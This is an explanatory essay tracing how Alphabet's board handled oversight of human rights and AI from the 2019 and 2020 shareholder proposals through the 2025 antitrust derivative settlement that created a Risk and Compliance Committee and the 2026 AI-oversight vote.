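Alphabet's board made its Audit Committee responsible for civil and human rights in 2020, then removed those words from the committee's charter in October 2025. The same day, it adopted a charter for a new Risk and Compliance Committee. That committee resembles the one shareholders requested in 2019, but the board created it to settle an antitrust lawsuit.

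### The human rights proposal of 2020

In November 2019, more than 80 institutional investors with nearly $10 trillion under management or advice wrote privately to Alphabet asking to discuss human rights. Alphabet refused, according to the solicitation letter that Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge filed in May 2020. The firm also complained that Alphabet had cut its quarterly calls with investors on social and environmental matters from an hour to 30 minutes, and had taken no live questions on the latest call.

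The firm then filed a new proposal, with Hermes of Britain, NEI Investments of Canada and Robeco of the Netherlands as the other lead filers. Aviva, AXA and the Church Commissioners for England were among the co-filers. The proposal, item 7 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020), asked for a Human Rights Risk Oversight Committee. It plainly revised the 2019 text, keeping the wording on independent directors, ongoing review and strategic guidance.

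The main change was that human rights replaced "societal consequences". This narrowed the subject but gave the committee a published standard to apply. The filers relied on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which governments endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should commit to respecting human rights, look for harm its business may cause, and remedy any harm that occurs. Harm is judged by how badly it affects people, so a committee applying the principles would have had to consider harms that cost Alphabet nothing.

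The filers also named algorithms, which the 2019 text had not, and warned that those choosing content for each user could worsen bias and spread disinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. In other respects they asked for less. The 2019 resolution had requested a public charter, but the new one left the charter, periodic reports and an outside advisory body to the board's discretion. It no longer suggested that workers elect any of the advisers.

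The board again said that a separate committee would duplicate existing work, in almost the same words as in 2019, but this time it gave better evidence. It said senior managers updated the directors quarterly on human rights at Google, which partly answered the earlier question of whether concerns reached the board. It also cited a human rights assessment that Google had commissioned for a tool that recognises celebrities' faces.

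Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge replied that the assessment covered a single technology and that receiving quarterly updates was passive oversight. The firm also noticed that the board had described commitments "across Google", which left out Waymo and Alphabet's health companies. It had made the same complaint about the AI Principles a year earlier, and the board had not addressed it.

### Why support nearly doubled

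The proposal failed on 3 June 2020 by 527,163,729 votes to 102,370,946, with 2,196,655 abstentions, according to the results Alphabet filed with the SEC. It received 16.2% support, compared with 8.8% for the 2019 proposal. If the founders still held about as many votes as in 2019 and cast them all against, support among the other shareholders rose from 22% to about 43%.

The most likely reason is a change in the advice investors received. In 2019 ISS backed the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it, but in 2020 both firms supported the new version, Saldanha reported. Two other proposals on social questions that both firms backed in 2019 received 17.5% and 12.4%, so 16.2% is about the usual result for a proposal of this kind with both recommendations.

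The larger group of filers and the clearer standard may also have helped, perhaps by persuading Glass Lewis, but there is no direct evidence of this because neither Alphabet nor the filers published a survey of voters' reasons. A general rise in discontent is a weaker explanation, because support for equal voting rose only from 30.0% to 31.6% and support for a report on pay gaps fell from 11.1% to 4.8%, although the pay gap proposal by then covered race as well as gender.

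The 2019 proposal won enough votes that shareholders could submit it again. Under the version of SEC Rule 14a-8 then in force, a company could leave out a repeat of a recent proposal if it had won less than 3% of the vote the first time, 6% the second time or 10% the third time. The SEC has since raised these thresholds to 5%, 15% and 25%.

### The Audit Committee's wider charter

Within a year of the 2020 vote, the board gave the Audit Committee some of the responsibility that the filers had wanted for a new body. Hennessy announced in Alphabet's *Notice of 2021 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2021) that the board had renamed it the Audit and Compliance Committee and amended its charter. Its duties now included data privacy and security, competition, civil and human rights, and sustainability. A later shareholder proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI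 Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, dates the human rights wording to 2020.

Hennessy did not explain what had prompted the change. The timing suggests that the vote had some influence. So does his announcement in the same paragraph that the board had adopted a majority standard for electing directors, which it had opposed when shareholders proposed it in 2019 and 2020. But the human rights filers had not asked for oversight of competition, so their proposal cannot explain the whole amendment. The 2019 proposal may have contributed indirectly, by leading to the 2020 human rights proposal.

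The amendment established which directors were responsible for human rights, and investors could now hold those directors accountable. It did little to address the filers' other complaint, that the committee lacked time and expertise. In April 2021 the committee had the same three members as in 2019, and it had met six times in 2020, no more than in 2018.

By 2023 some shareholders doubted that the arrangement worked. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* gives the text of a proposal requesting an independent assessment of how well the Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw "material risks to public well-being", again beyond legal compliance. Despite the title, the proposal did not ask for a new committee. The filers quoted a list of ten kinds of risk that the existing committee had to oversee, from finance to human rights. As remedies, they proposed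 more frequent meetings, more experts, training for directors, or moving some risks to a separate committee. These remedies suggest that the filers thought the committee had too much to do, though they did not argue this directly.

The filers mostly cited legal trouble. Google had paid $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 states over location tracking, and another $100 million in a class action over Google Photos. The filers also objected that Google had forced out researchers who raised concerns about bias and ethics in AI. The settlements fit poorly with a request that went beyond legal compliance, since an ordinary compliance review should have caught the same problems. Support was 8.4%, according to ICCR (2023), about half the 2020 figure and close to the 2019 figure.

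The next proposal focused on AI. Its filers, whose case Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) published, accepted that the committee's charter covered privacy and human rights, but argued that AI mattered enough for the board to name it explicitly. They could not tell how the directors resolved conflicts between the AI Principles and Alphabet's financial goals. They also argued that, whatever the effect on Alphabet's own profits, harm its AI did elsewhere could reduce the value of shareholders' other investments, because many shareholders own stock across the whole economy.

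### A new committee from a lawsuit

The board eventually created a separate committee because of a derivative lawsuit, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for employees of Bucks County, sued in December 2021. They accused Page, Brin, Pichai, Hennessy and others of failing in their duties over Google's alleged anticompetitive conduct. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

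The two sides filed a settlement on 30 May 2025. Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) required the board to create a Risk and Compliance Committee, remove certain regulatory and compliance matters from the audit committee's charter, and change that committee's name back to the Audit Committee. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Alphabet also agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.

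Judge Rita Lin asked which of the promised reforms the lawsuit had produced. Alphabet conceded in its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it had begun many of the management changes from about 2022, partly because regulation was changing around the world. The board committee did not yet exist. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) records that a week later Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told the judge that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that he did not believe the company would have agreed to it otherwise. He called it the biggest fight of the negotiations, bigger than the money.

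Both sides had a motive to credit the lawsuit, since they wanted the judge to approve the settlement and the pension funds' lawyers wanted $80 million in fees. But their account is consistent with the board's refusal to create a separate committee in 2019 and 2020. Alphabet's lawyer now presented such a committee as the main part of the settlement, and he expected the new arrangements to become a model for other technology companies.

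The hearing also produced an account of the board's minutes, which the sponsor of the 2019 proposal could not obtain. The pension funds had used shareholders' right to inspect company records. Their lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, told the judge that directors had received reports of antitrust complaints, but that he had found no sign in the minutes that anything changed as a result. He said that other warnings never reached the board and that the audit committee was mainly concerned with the numbers, much as Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge had argued in 2019. Coughlin was an advocate, and the case settled before a court tested his account. His account also concerned competition, so it is only indirect evidence about the oversight of misinformation or AI. Still, it casts doubt on the board's assurance that its existing structure was enough.

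The judge gave final approval on 30 September 2025 and cut the fees to $37 million, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. She entered judgment on 22 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025), and the board adopted the new committee's charter the same day.

A 2026 proposal on AI oversight cannot have led Alphabet to create the committee, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that it did. The parties had agreed on the substance of the settlement by March 2025, and the proposal's text refers to the charter changes of October 2025, so its filers must have written it after the committee existed. Neither lawyer mentioned the 2019 or 2020 proposals at the hearing. Years of such requests may have made the idea more familiar, but nothing in the court papers connects them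 to the committee.

### How the committee compares with the 2019 request

The right-hand column of the table draws on the charter and membership list in Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*.

| | Requested in 2019 | Created in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Independent directors with relevant experience | Independent directors; the charter requires no particular experience |
| Subject | Potential societal consequences of products and services | Alphabet's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and its compliance with the law |
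| Beyond the law? | Yes, expressly | Partly, through policy, reputation and "social or political issues" that matter to its operations |
| Role in strategy | Guidance on strategic decisions | Reviews risks and management's response; reports to the board |
| Frequency | Ongoing review | At least four meetings a year |
| Public charter | Yes | Yes |
| Outside advice | Consider a standing advisory board | May hire advisers at Alphabet's expense |

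The new committee's remit extends beyond legal compliance. Its directors could examine a video site's recommendations or a chatbot's effect on children if they thought Alphabet's reputation was at stake. But the committee oversees risks "facing Alphabet", whereas the 2019 sponsor wanted directors to start from the effects on society. Directors might therefore never consider a harm that regulators, customers and the press ignored, even though the 2019 proposal would have covered it.

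The charter does not mention AI or human rights. The committee is also not responsible for risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly, so an investor cannot tell from the charter which directors deal with AI. The 2019 sponsor had wanted a public charter to make such responsibilities clear.

The committee's membership is another weakness. Roger Ferguson chairs it, and the other members are Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The same three people make up Alphabet's Audit Committee, which Ferguson also chairs. The board has separated the subjects without bringing in anyone new, so the old objections about time and expertise still apply. The Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025, and Washington also chairs the committee on pay. A separate agenda should at least stop the accounts from crowding out discussion of other risks.

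The new committee is stronger in one respect than the one proposed in 2019, because most of the settlement's terms last at least four years and the court kept the power to enforce them. The pension funds had more leverage than the sponsor of the 2019 advisory proposal because they could take their claim to trial.

### Human rights disappear, and a vote on AI

When the board revised the audit charter in October 2025, it removed privacy and security, competition, civil and human rights, sustainability and reputation. Some of these subjects clearly moved to the new committee, but human rights did not appear in either the revised audit charter or the new committee's charter. The settlement's clause on the audit charter concerned regulatory and compliance matters, so it does not explain why the board did not include human rights in the new committee's charter.

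SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that acts for institutional investors, criticised the board for giving too little explanation. It said no committee was now clearly responsible for human rights. That is fair, although the new committee could still consider the subject as a matter of policy or reputation. The text of SHARE's proposal wrongly says that Alphabet also removed human rights from the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter, which was new and had never included them.

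SHARE filed the proposal for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada, together with Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA. They asked the board to amend the Audit Committee's charter to give the committee formal oversight of how Alphabet develops and deploys AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee and the full board would discuss significant matters such as AI strategy, regulation and whether the company was following its own AI policies. The filers pointed out that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had already made a board committee responsible for AI.

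The board replied that it had enough technical knowledge and had just created the Risk and Compliance Committee. The new committee gave the board some reason to reject this particular request, which would have had the Audit Committee oversee AI just after the board had narrowed that committee's work to finance and operations. But it was a weaker answer to the underlying concern, which the board could have met by adding a line on AI to the new committee's charter.

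The proposal received 3.73% of the vote on 5 June 2026, or about 9% excluding the founders' votes, assuming they opposed it. Shareholders did show some concern about AI: at the same meeting, a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation received 9.26%, and one on the data used to train AI received 12.21%. Some investors may have accepted the new committee as sufficient, or thought the Audit Committee was the wrong place for the work. Because the result was below the SEC's current 5% minimum for a first vote, Alphabet could leave a repeat of the proposal off its 2027 ballot.
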